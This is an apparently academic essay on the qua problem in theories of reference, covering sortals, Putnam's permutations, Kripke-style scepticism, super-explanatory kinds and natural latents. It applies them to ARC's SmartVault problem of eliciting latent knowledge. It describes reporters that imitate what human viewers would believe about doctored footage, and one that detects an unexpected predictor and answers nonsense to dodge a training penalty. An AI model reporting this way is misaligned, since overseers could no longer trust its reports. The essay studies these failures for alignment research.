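The requirement of shared descriptions prevents this in simple cases. The owner believes that diamonds scratch glass, and a carbon lattice explains why they do, but a viewer's belief does not. The requirement helps less when the candidates are more alike. If both versions of B, the lattice of carbon and the lattice with the natural mix of isotopes, explained everything the owner believed about diamonds, the reporter's disposition would decide what the owner had meant all along.

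Counting only people as the later speakers would be safer. They could study the predictor's theory, decide which of its distinctions matter to them and then say what "diamond" had referred to. But they would first have to understand the theory, which requires some of the translation the reporter was meant to provide. The owner of the vault also wants an answer tonight, before any later speakers have decided. Iikawa and Sasaki accept that reference to natural kinds is always provisional, so on their account the reporter could give only a provisional answer.

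## What fixes the reference of the sortal itself

The sortal "animal" can help to fix the reference of "cat" only if "animal" already refers to animals. If the hybrid rule applies to every word, "animal" must have got its referent from samples and a further sortal, perhaps "living thing", which needed a sortal of its own:

cat ← animal ← living thing ← material object ← …

Under the hybrid rule, a sortal helps fix what a word refers to, but the sortal is itself a word whose reference must be fixed. If words get their referents one at a time, this chain must go on forever, return to an earlier word, or end with a word that refers without a sortal. It can't go on forever, because nobody has learned infinitely many words, and it can't form a circle, because no word in the circle could get its referent first. So some words must refer in a way that the hybrid rule does not describe.

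### The first descriptions

Reinikainen counts this regress among the faults that hybrid theories inherit from descriptivism, and asks "where do the initial descriptions come from?" A trivial description such as "that thing" would need no sortal, but it wouldn't rule out any candidates. Stanford and Kitcher propose describing what a thing does, but such a description also relies on words whose reference must already be fixed. "Catches mice" helps to fix the reference of "cat" only if "mice" already refers to mice.

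Reinikainen also cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's evidence that children learn "dog" before "animal" and "car" before "vehicle". Children also find it more natural to classify a new object under a category like "dog" than under one like "animal", so they apparently don't learn the narrower words first just because they hear them more often. Reinikainen conjectures that the first human speakers could likewise refer to kinds before they could describe them by any wider category, but concedes that nobody knows how language began.

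The evidence about children is weaker than the regress argument. A child who learns "dog" from adults is borrowing the word, and Devitt and Sterelny don't require borrowers to have the sortal. A child may also think of dogs as animals before learning the word "animal", but that thought needs a referent too. According to Jutronić, Devitt and Sterelny hold that a word's reference depends on the reference of the mental word it expresses, so the regress starts again with thoughts.

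### Which variables concern material objects

A translator faces the same regress. We avoided it in the four-variable model of the vault by specifying that B was about the stone and C about the camera's picture. Without that information, the translator would first have to decide which variables concern material objects. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible lists of such variables, since each variable can be included or left out. A candidate remains possible if the list includes every variable it uses.

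| Variables on the list | Number of such lists | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, but not C | 2 | "A and B" (right) |
| A and C, but not B | 2 | "A and C" (wrong) |
| A, B and C | 2 | both |
| Any other combination | 10 | none |

A translator that chose a list at random would be as likely to keep only the wrong function as only the right one. To do better than chance, it needs a translation of "material object", and if the hybrid rule is its only method, translating that term requires another sortal.

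### Kusch's sceptic and Douglas's reply

In 2006 Martin Kusch argued that sortals also expose the hybrid theory to a form of scepticism that Kripke described in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone whose past additions have all involved numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant a different function, "quus":

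x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every past answer fits both functions, and the sceptic can reinterpret any instructions the person followed. The sceptic concludes that no fact determines that the person meant plus. Similarly, the functions that fit the vault's labels agree in every training state but diverge elsewhere.

In *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, Douglas (2018) explains how Kusch applies meaning scepticism to names. The sceptic claims that "Kripke" refers to Kripnam, who is Kripke before 2006 and Putnam afterwards. A causal theorist can answer that Putnam played no part in Kripke's baptism. But if the namer had to think of the baby as an individual, the sceptic can claim that "individual" meant "quindividual", something spread over the lives of two people. Kusch concludes that causal theorists need the namer's thoughts to solve the qua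 problem, but can't answer the sceptic if they rely on those thoughts.

Alexander Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, agrees that the causal theory fails against the sceptic, but his reason is that Kripnam is Kripke until the date of the switch, so Kripnam was at the baptism too. This reason does not involve the namer's thoughts, so if it is right, a theorist who gives up sortals is no safer from the sceptic, and Kusch's argument is not a special problem for hybrid theories.

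Douglas defends the hybrid theory with assertability conditions, the circumstances in which a community accepts an assertion, and argues that they depend on the causal history of the words, including the words a namer thinks with. Speakers would not accept "individual" as a word for something that is Kripke one year and Putnam the next, which rules out the sceptic's interpretation. Jafarov (2020), in *The qua-problem, meaning scepticism, and the life-world*, also defends the theory, using Edmund Husserl's notion of the shared everyday world, but claims to overcome only some aspects of the problem.

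Jutronić objects that acceptance by other speakers matters for borrowing a word but does not explain what determined its first use. The sceptic can also reinterpret the record of what people have accepted so far. Douglas claims only that assertability conditions constrain how people use "individual", not that they make it mean one particular thing.

That is not enough for the SmartVault. If a thief has doctored the picture, people watching the screen would still accept "The diamond is safe", so a reporter that accepted sentences by their standards would be a human simulator.

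### Putnam's "just more theory"

Putnam's argument applies to any attempt to fix reference by adding to what people believe. *On Determining Reference* (Devitt, 1997) illustrates it with the sentence "Nana is a cat", which is true if "Nana" stands for Nana and "cat" for cats, but also if "Nana" stands for Fido, a neighbour's dog, and "cat" for dogs. Putnam argues that even an ideal theory, one that meets every observational and theoretical test, would be true under many such interpretations.

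One way to construct them is to rearrange what the words stand for. Let I be the ordinary interpretation, and let π be a one-to-one rearrangement of all the things in the world. A new interpretation I* gives each name n and each general word F a new referent:

I*(n) = π(I(n))

I*(F) = {π(x) : x ∈ I(F)}

The sentence "n is F" is true under I* exactly when π(I(n)) is in I*(F), that is, when I(n) is in I(F). If I* reinterprets words for relations in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. A world of ten things, each with a name, has 10! = 3,628,800 such interpretations.

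A sortal doesn't help fix the reference of "cat" if it only adds another sentence to the theory. "Cats are animals" stays true because the rearrangement changes the referent of "animal" along with that of "cat". A causal theorist may add that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam dismisses this as just more theory, since "cause" can be reinterpreted too.

Devitt replies that causation itself fixes reference, however someone interprets the sentence "Causation fixes reference". But he came to think this answer was incomplete, because the use of "cat" is also causally related to dogs. In his view, the relation to cats is special because it helps explain what people do. If someone near Nana, a cat, thinks "I love that cat" and strokes her, interpreting the thought as being about dogs doesn't explain the action.

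This is a good reason to reject the dog interpretation, but anyone who strokes a cat also strokes a mammal, so the qua problem remains.

### Cheap interpretations

The four-variable model shows how Putnam's argument affects a translator that treats the sortal as one more sentence to make true. It can exchange the stone and the picture throughout:

| Words | Ordinary interpretation | Exchanged interpretation |
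|---|---|---|
| "the stone is diamond" | B | C |
| "the camera shows diamond" | C | B |
| "concerns a stone" | true of B | true of C |
| "concerns a picture" | true of C | true of B |

B equals C in every training state, so both interpretations fit all the labels. Under both, "the stone is diamond" is also about a stone. A reliable label from a state in which the camera is wrong would fit only one of them, but in this example people can't provide one.

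A reporter could also construct a new interpretation for each question. It would work out what the labeller would answer, then search for a way of matching the words to the predictor's variables that makes this answer true. If the labeller would say that there is a diamond on the pedestal, and the lights happen to be on, the reporter could let the sentence stand for D. Such interpretations are easy to find, because a large network nearly always contains some function with the required value. Every answer would be true under the interpretation chosen for it, but the reporter would give the same answers as a human simulator. Training a reporter to say only what is true under some interpretation therefore hardly restricts it. The answers have to be true under the intended interpretation, which is what the translator was looking for.

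A reporter that must use a single interpretation for all questions can't improvise in this way. But it can still swap B and C, or always match "diamond" with the predictor's model of what viewers believe.

Christiano and colleagues suggested penalising reporters that are consistent with many different predictors, since a reporter that ignores how its predictor works should be consistent with almost any predictor. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, a reporter that first tests whether the predictor works as expected and gives nonsense answers if it doesn't. Such a reporter can avoid the penalty without translating anything.

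### Sortals supplied by perception

In 1990 Sterelny suggested that the chain of sortals ends in concepts that perception supplies. In Jutronić's example, the light that reaches the eye from a red surface varies through the day, but the visual system corrects for this because its biological function is to represent the surface's colour. The resulting concept is therefore of a colour, not of an intensity of light. People may also have a rough perceptual pattern for tigers, but some tigers would not fit it and some things that aren't tigers would, so fixing the reference still requires contact with actual tigers.

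A perceptual pattern could stop the regress because it is not a description in further words. It is less clear that perception can supply a sortal as definite as "animal species". Stanford and Kitcher wrote in 2000 that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown how such basic terms could avoid the qua problem.

Alexander Miller raises a related difficulty for Maddy's proposal that groups of brain cells settle what a namer is responding to. Fool's gold may activate the cells that respond to gold, while a distant piece of gold may not. A theorist has to say which of these cases are mistakes without assuming that the cells represent gold.

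Even if people are born with a concept of a material object, a predictor doesn't inherit it. Developers could build a separate part into the predictor for tracking objects, but training might make that part track patches of the image instead, so they would have to find out what it represented before using it as a sortal.

### Biological function and training

In 1999, Devitt and Sterelny were attracted to a similar answer, that a grounding is in rabbits because it involves a perceptual state whose function is to represent rabbits. Jutronić considers this the most promising approach and finds support for it in Karen Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). In Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents C if the system that produces it has the function of producing it in response to C. A system's function is what natural selection favoured it for doing. For example, a frog's visual state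 can represent something small, dark and moving, rather than a fly or food.

Neander also addresses the ambiguity about which link in a causal chain a state represents. Prey affects the light that reaches the frog, and the light affects the frog's visual state. The state represents the prey's visible features rather than the light if the visual system evolved to respond to those features by responding to the light, and not the other way round. A translator needs a similar distinction to distinguish a stone from a picture of it.

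However, Neander applies the theory only to perceptual states that don't involve concepts, and calls the step from these to human thought the "ramping-up problem". The theory therefore doesn't cover "animal" or "material object". The frog example also suggests that function yields rather thin contents. By the same reasoning, the state that Devitt and Sterelny describe might represent only something furry with long ears.

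Training resembles natural selection in that it keeps changes to the weights that improve the predictor's score. But that score depends only on the footage the predictor forecasts. Light is useful to the frog as a sign of prey, whereas the stone is useful to the predictor as a sign of what the camera will show next. So a variable's function doesn't clearly settle whether it represents the stone or the footage.

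Dan Ryder's 2004 theory of the cerebral cortex may be easier to adapt, because it concerns prediction. According to Jutronić's summary, Ryder proposes that a brain cell adjusts its connections until it is tuned to the source of a set of correlations. Horses are the source of a set that includes neighing, hooves and manes, while animals are the source of a more abstract set that includes moving spontaneously. What a cell represents depends on which set guided its adjustment.

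Artificial networks learn differently, but developers can repeat a network's training with altered data, which nobody can do with evolution. For instance, they could remove all footage of stones scratching glass and see whether a certain variable still forms. The result would be evidence about which correlations shaped the variable, though matching variables between two trained networks is also a translation problem.

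### Lewis's natural properties

In "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), Lewis accepted that reference can't depend only on making people's theories true. His remedy, as Chalmers explains in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, is that the correct interpretation best combines fit to what people believe with the naturalness of the properties it assigns to their words. The perfectly natural properties are the fundamental ones of physics, and another property is more natural the more easily it can be defined in terms of these. "Gold" therefore refers to the element and not to the category "gold or fool's gold". Speakers don't need a sortal to exclude the odd category, or any beliefs about naturalness.

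Chalmers doubts that naturalness can fix reference independently of speakers' judgements. If it could override them, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. If it never overrides them, it seems to be part of what speakers already believe, since they judge for themselves that "gold" means the element. Naturalness might still decide between referents that fit speakers' beliefs equally well, but Chalmers finds it odd that "natural" would then be the only word whose reference it needs to fix directly.

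Alexander Miller points out that the world can determine whether two samples belong to the same kind without determining which kind "gold" names. Naturalness might determine which kind it names, but Miller thinks this would be a major addition to the causal theory, and that anyone who made it would have to answer Kripke's objections to relying on simplicity.

To apply Lewis's remedy to a machine, developers would have to choose a standard for measuring naturalness. They could measure how simply each candidate can be defined in terms of the predictor's variables. But in a model that tracks atoms, this could favour the camera's picture over the diamond, just as a preference for simple functions could. They could use real physics as the standard instead, but then they would have to know what a candidate represents before they could say how natural it is.

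### Fitting all the words at once

The regress arises because it seems that we must fix the referents of words one at a time. A translator could instead choose referents for "cat", "animal", "material object" and every other word together, so that as many of people's beliefs as possible are true. Sortals could then depend on one another in a circle without this being a fault, just as the unknowns in simultaneous equations do.

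Putnam's rearrangements show that overall fit is not enough, though. Chalmers connects them with Newman's problem. If fit alone determines what the non-logical words stand for, a theory makes almost no claim about the world except how many things it contains. Chalmers thinks a few basic words may get their referents in some other way, after which descriptions could fix the referents of many others. Something must also connect each word with the right beliefs, and the inferences people draw with the word may do this.

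A translator has a useful starting point because developers know what the predictor's inputs and outputs are. Without needing a sortal, they can identify which inputs encode actions and, because they connected the camera, which numbers encode footage.

The translator can then use how the predictor computes its forecasts, as well as sentences about causes. This parallels Devitt's reply to Putnam. Suppose that changing B alters the forecasts for both the picture and a scratch test, while changing C alters only the forecast for the picture. People believe that a stone affects its picture and that a picture doesn't affect whether the stone scratches glass, so exchanging B and C no longer fits what they believe.

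ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* takes a related approach, looking for the reason particular correlations appear in a model's output. Its test case is the glider, an object that moves diagonally in the Game of Life, and ARC suggests the same approach would apply to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory.

Joint fitting works in the SmartVault only if people's beliefs about how stones affect cameras and glass are accurate and detailed enough to tell the candidates apart. Those beliefs may distinguish the stone from its picture, but a carbon lattice and a carbon lattice with the natural mix of isotopes would pass the same tests until someone measured the isotopes.

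## Grounding a word without any sortal

The regress of sortals can end only if some words get their referents without a sortal. Richard Miller, Max Deutsch and Reinikainen think words for familiar kinds, such as kangaroos, elephants and cats, can refer without one, because the causes of a naming already single out one kind. If any of them is right, the hybrid theory is unnecessary for these words. They need to show this only for some words, and Reinikainen sets aside highly theoretical ones such as "electron".

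### Miller's reliable ability

Sterelny had required a namer to be able to recognise members of the kind. In 1992 Miller kept this ability but added a condition on what causes it. As Jutronić reports it, a speaker S who perceives a sample x can ground the word N in the kind Q if:

x, as a member of Q, causes S to acquire a reliable ability to discriminate Qs.

For example, someone who has seen a kangaroo may later think "kangaroo" when they see another one, but not when they see other marsupials or other tourist attractions. They needn't know which features gave them this tendency. Miller notes that children who know fewer than a hundred words already react differently to dogs and cats. On this view, people can use the two words because of the underlying natures of dogs and cats, and the descriptions people come up with are by-products.

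The phrase "as a member of Q" needs explaining, since the animal is both a kangaroo and a marsupial. Miller explains it with counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different, and seems to offer one for each possible referent. The word stands for marsupials only if the speaker would have learned to recognise marsupials by meeting one that was not a kangaroo. This counterfactual is probably false, because someone who met a koala would learn to recognise koalas. The word stands for kangaroos only if the speaker would have learned to recognise kangaroos by meeting one that was not a marsupial, which is hard to assess because every kangaroo is a marsupial.

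Jutronić objects that the namer faces a kangaroo and a marsupial at the same time, and that the counterfactuals can't determine which ability will take priority. Miller says that "the qua is built into the causal powers themselves", but marsupials have causal powers too. Jutronić also thinks the example of children shows that people react to dogs as dogs, but doesn't answer the question of what makes this the correct description of their reaction.

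Jutronić also objects that people can refer to a kind they can't reliably recognise. Reinikainen agrees, and points out that someone who has seen only very hairy cats might hesitate to call a hairless one a cat, although it is one. Similarly, if the owner of the SmartVault has only ever seen diamonds on a screen, they may have learned to tell things that look like diamonds from things that don't. Miller's formula would then ground "diamond" in the class of things that look like diamonds, which includes good fakes.

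### The beaker and the elephant

Deutsch's argument, which Papic sets out in order to criticise it, starts from an ordinary case of causation. Someone pours hot acid into a glass beaker, and the beaker breaks because the liquid is hot, not because it is acidic. Deutsch thinks the elephant likewise caused Adam to name it by being an elephant, not by being loud.

Deutsch doesn't say what makes one property causally relevant and another irrelevant. Papic supplies a test from the works Deutsch cites. Suppose an event c has the property F and causes an event e that has the property G. Then F is relevant if e would not have had G had c lacked F. By this test, the liquid's heat is relevant to the beaker's breaking and its acidity is not, as Deutsch would expect, since a cold liquid would not have broken the beaker but a hot, non-acidic one would have.

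But the test doesn't show that heat was the only relevant property. The beaker might also have survived if the glass had been thicker or the pressure in the room different. This doesn't matter for beakers, because nobody expects a breakage to have a single cause. A word, however, needs a single referent, and several properties pass the test when we apply it to Adam:

| Change to the scene | Would Adam still have introduced the word? | Relevant? |
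|---|---|---|
| The creature is silent | yes | no |
| The creature is not an elephant | probably not | yes |
| The creature is not a mammal | probably not | yes |
| The creature is microscopic | no | yes |
| Adam does not intend to name anything | no | yes |

The third row brings back the original problem. A creature that isn't a mammal isn't an elephant, so if being an elephant is relevant, being a mammal seems to be relevant too.

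Deutsch might reply that only one of these is the cause and that the others are background conditions. After a house fire, people blame the fallen candle and not the oxygen in the room, although both were necessary. Papic answers that many events have more than one cause even by this standard. Most philosophers also think that the line between causes and background conditions depends on the interests of whoever is explaining the event. A theory that relied on this line would make the referent of "elephant" depend on those interests too.

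Papic also doubts that being an elephant always passes the test. Adam might have decided that morning to give the name "elephant" to the next animal he saw, in which case a mouse would have received the name if he had seen one instead. Whether the animal's species makes a difference therefore depends on what Adam intends. Deutsch accepts that a namer must intend to name something, but denies that the namer needs any particular conception of it. Papic asks why, if intentions are among the relevant causes anyway, we shouldn't let their content fix the referent, which would give us a hybrid theory.

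Papic's argument that too many properties are relevant is stronger than the argument from intentions. Every naming requires an intention to name, but it doesn't follow that the intention has to include a sortal. Still, the mouse case is a problem for Deutsch. If Adam had met a mouse that morning, "elephant" would presumably have become a word for mice, even though being a mouse made no difference to whether he introduced the word. So a property can be the referent without being causally relevant in Papic's sense.

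### The property that explains the others

Reinikainen adds a step between the kind and the naming. The cat's whiskers, hunting and cuteness cause someone to name it, and being a cat explains why it has all these features together. The word refers to whatever explains this combination of features.

This idea comes from the metaphysics of kinds. Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau (2020), in *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory*, argue that a kind typically has a super-explanatory property, one that explains all the properties common to the kind's members. Reinikainen requires only that it explain the vast majority of them, especially those that people can readily perceive. For water, the super-explanatory property is its molecular structure, which explains its boiling and freezing points and why it dissolves so many things. For cats, Reinikainen takes it to be their genetic material together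 with their evolutionary history, given the environment they grow up in. The explanation runs in only one direction. Being a cat explains why an animal has whiskers, but not the other way around, since a tiger cub has them too.

An anonymous reviewer objected that being a feline or a mammal is also super-explanatory, though of different properties. Reinikainen answers with an argument about subsets. Let A be the set of all the features that someone can perceive in a particular cat. Let C contain the features in A that being a cat explains, F those that being a feline explains, and M those that being a mammal explains. Then:

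M ⊂ F ⊂ C ⊂ A

The set C doesn't have to include everything in A, as long as being a cat explains the vast majority of the perceived features and being a feline or a mammal does not. Reinikainen concludes that the word refers to cats.

The reviewer also worried that nobody could then ground a word for anything wider than a species. Reinikainen replies that a property is super-explanatory only relative to the features the namer perceives. Someone who applies "animal" to several species perceives a different set of features, and being an animal explains those. People can therefore name cats first and animals later, so the regress of sortals never starts.

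The account also avoids the problem of false sortals. If cats turned out to be demons, the namer would still have perceived the same whiskers, and something about the demons would still explain those whiskers, so "cat" would refer to that kind of demon. The referent doesn't depend on what people find useful, either. Putnam imagined silicon-based creatures on Mars that look like tigers, and thought that whether they count as tigers depends on the context. For Reinikainen they are not tigers, even if a zoo would exhibit them as tigers, because a different property explains their stripes.

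Reinikainen admits that this leaves part of the qua problem unsolved. If someone sees a cat for a few seconds, the cat as it is during those seconds presumably has the same effects on them as the whole cat, so the features they perceive can't show which of the two the word is about. The same problem faces Miller's claim that a speaker learns to think "George" on meeting George and not on meeting a time-slice of George, since nobody meets George without meeting a time-slice of him. Reinikainen suggests that a solution may come from work on the more general question of how to choose between causes that account for an effect equally well.

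### Why stop at cats?

The subset argument compares cats only with wider kinds. If the animal is a Siamese, its breed explains everything that being a cat explains, and also explains its colouring. Its particular set of genes, or genotype, explains even more. Suppose someone meets one Siamese cat and notices ten features, which an invented example might divide up as follows:

| Kind | Features it adds to those already explained | Total explained |
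|---|---|---|
| mammal | fur, whiskers, ears that stick out | 3 |
| feline | retractable claws, short face | 5 |
| cat | slit pupils, small body, meow | 8 |
| Siamese | dark markings on a pale coat | 9 |
| cat with this genotype | kink in the tail | 10 |

Let E(K) be the set of perceived features that being a K explains. The sets F and M were subsets of C because being a cat includes being a feline and a mammal. The same reasoning applies to any narrower kind K′:

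if K′ ⊂ K, then E(K) ⊆ E(K′)

So if the word refers to whichever kind explains the most, it refers to cats with this genotype and excludes most other cats. In a predictor that tracks atoms, the finest variable for a stone is the complete arrangement of its atoms, which explains every scratch and fleck the owner can see. If the owner had introduced "diamond" for a single stone, this rule would apply the word only to exact copies of that stone.

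Reinikainen requires only that the kind explain the vast majority of the features. Being a cat might meet this requirement, but so would being a Siamese or having this genotype. A defender could choose the widest kind that meets the requirement. A threshold of 75% would then give cats, but 50% would give felines and 90% would give Siamese cats, so choosing the threshold amounts to choosing the kind.

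The result also depends on how we count features. If we count the pale coat, dark ears and dark paws as three features instead of one, being a cat explains 8 out of 12, and being a Siamese explains 11. At the same threshold of 75%, the word now refers to Siamese cats.

Godman and colleagues' definition of a super-explanatory property excludes the breed only if we already know that the kind is cats. As Reinikainen explains, they define such a property by the features common to a kind, and a Siamese cat's markings are not common to cats. On Reinikainen's own account, another animal counts as a cat if it has "roughly" the same genetic material and evolutionary history as the first. This leaves a similar gap, because two Siamese cats are roughly the same in these respects, and so, by a looser standard, are a cat and a lynx.

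### Samples that differ

Varied samples help a great deal. Suppose people use the new word for a Siamese, a tabby and a Persian, and the rule considers only the features that all three share. The markings and the kinked tail drop out, leaving eight features. Being a cat explains all eight, and being a feline explains five. Being a Siamese is no longer a candidate, since two of the samples are not Siamese.

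The example of "animal" seems to require that only shared features count, though Reinikainen doesn't say so. If someone names a cat, a snake and an ant, being an animal explains few of the features on a combined list, which would include whiskers, scales and antennae. It explains much of what the three share, such as moving and feeding.

A drawback of the causal account is that one sample is no longer enough to ground a word. In the hybrid theory, a person who thinks "animal species" can ground "cat" in a single Siamese. On the causal account, that person must also encounter another kind of cat, such as a tabby. If a village had only Siamese cats, its word would refer only to Siamese cats. A villager who applied it to a visiting tabby would at first be mistaken, though it seems more likely that the villager would be right.

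Varied samples also help only if someone thinks to vary the relevant feature, and nobody who names diamonds would set out to include a stone of pure carbon-12. But the idea of explanation helps here, as it did with Stanford and Kitcher's rule, because the two versions of B explain a diamond's hardness and sparkle equally well. Reinikainen leaves open how reference is fixed when more than one property is super-explanatory. A natural rule for such ties is to prefer the wider kind, so "diamond" would cover the carbon-12 stone.

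This rule has its own risks. The widest kind that explains all eight features of the three cats may be the genus *Felis*, which also includes wildcats and sand cats. And the two versions of B tie only until someone measures the slight difference in density between the stones. If the perceived features include density at that precision, the natural mix explains one more feature than the lattice does, and the word covers only stones with that mix.

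A translator that followed Reinikainen should therefore use the features that people perceived when they introduced the word, not everything the predictor's sensors can detect. Otherwise, better sensors would make human words narrower. But the translator also needs the information that these features belong to the stone. If the owner saw every feature on one screen, the picture on that screen would explain everything the owner saw, and a theory without sortals can't exclude it simply for being a picture.

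### Variables that two models must share

The finest-variable problem would matter less if people and machines had to share some variables whatever else their models contained. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result of this kind. A latent is a variable that a model infers instead of observing directly. A latent Λ is natural with respect to two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

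- Mediation: once Λ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. We can measure it from any reasonably large part of the gas, and once we know it, the motions of the molecules in one part give us almost no information about those in a distant part.

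Suppose a person and a predictor assign the same probabilities to the two observations, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell show that the person's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the predictor's if and only if the person's latent is natural. This is the function f that a direct translator needs. It exists because mediation ensures that the predictor's latent contains any information the two observations share, and redundancy makes the person's latent part of that shared information. Without redundancy, the guarantee fails because the predictor could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent, and the person's latent would have to be recoverable from each.

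The result still holds when the two conditions are only approximately true. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Either batch nearly always shows which side is more common, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's exact bias can also work this out, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

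The two conditions limit how fine or coarse a variable can be, which Reinikainen's rule does not. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two animals that always belong to the same species but otherwise vary at random. The first animal's genotype fails redundancy, because we can't infer it from the second animal. Being a mammal fails mediation, because even if we already know that both animals are mammals, hearing the first meow tells us that the second probably meows too. The species comes close to meeting both conditions. But if the two animals always belonged to the same breed, the natural latent would be the breed, so someone still has to choose which observations to compare, much as someone had to choose varied samples. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

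*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes natural latents as a first answer to whether models that make identical predictions must have translatable variables. It also mentions Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which allows a separate variable for each group of observations. Two models might then share one variable for a cat's breed, another for its species and another for mammals. This would make translation easier, but it wouldn't determine which of them "cat" stands for.

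The assumption of identical predictions is a serious limitation for the SmartVault, because the predictor is useful only if it forecasts better than the vault's owner does. In an online discussion of *Natural Latents*, the authors say that their theorems are not always reliable when the two models' predictions agree only approximately, although another version of the result is reliable. A commenter there adds that people often care about things that typical sensors do not determine. Whether the stone is diamond is one of them if a thief may have doctored the footage. The owner's variable then fails redundancy, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the predictor contains anything to translate it into.
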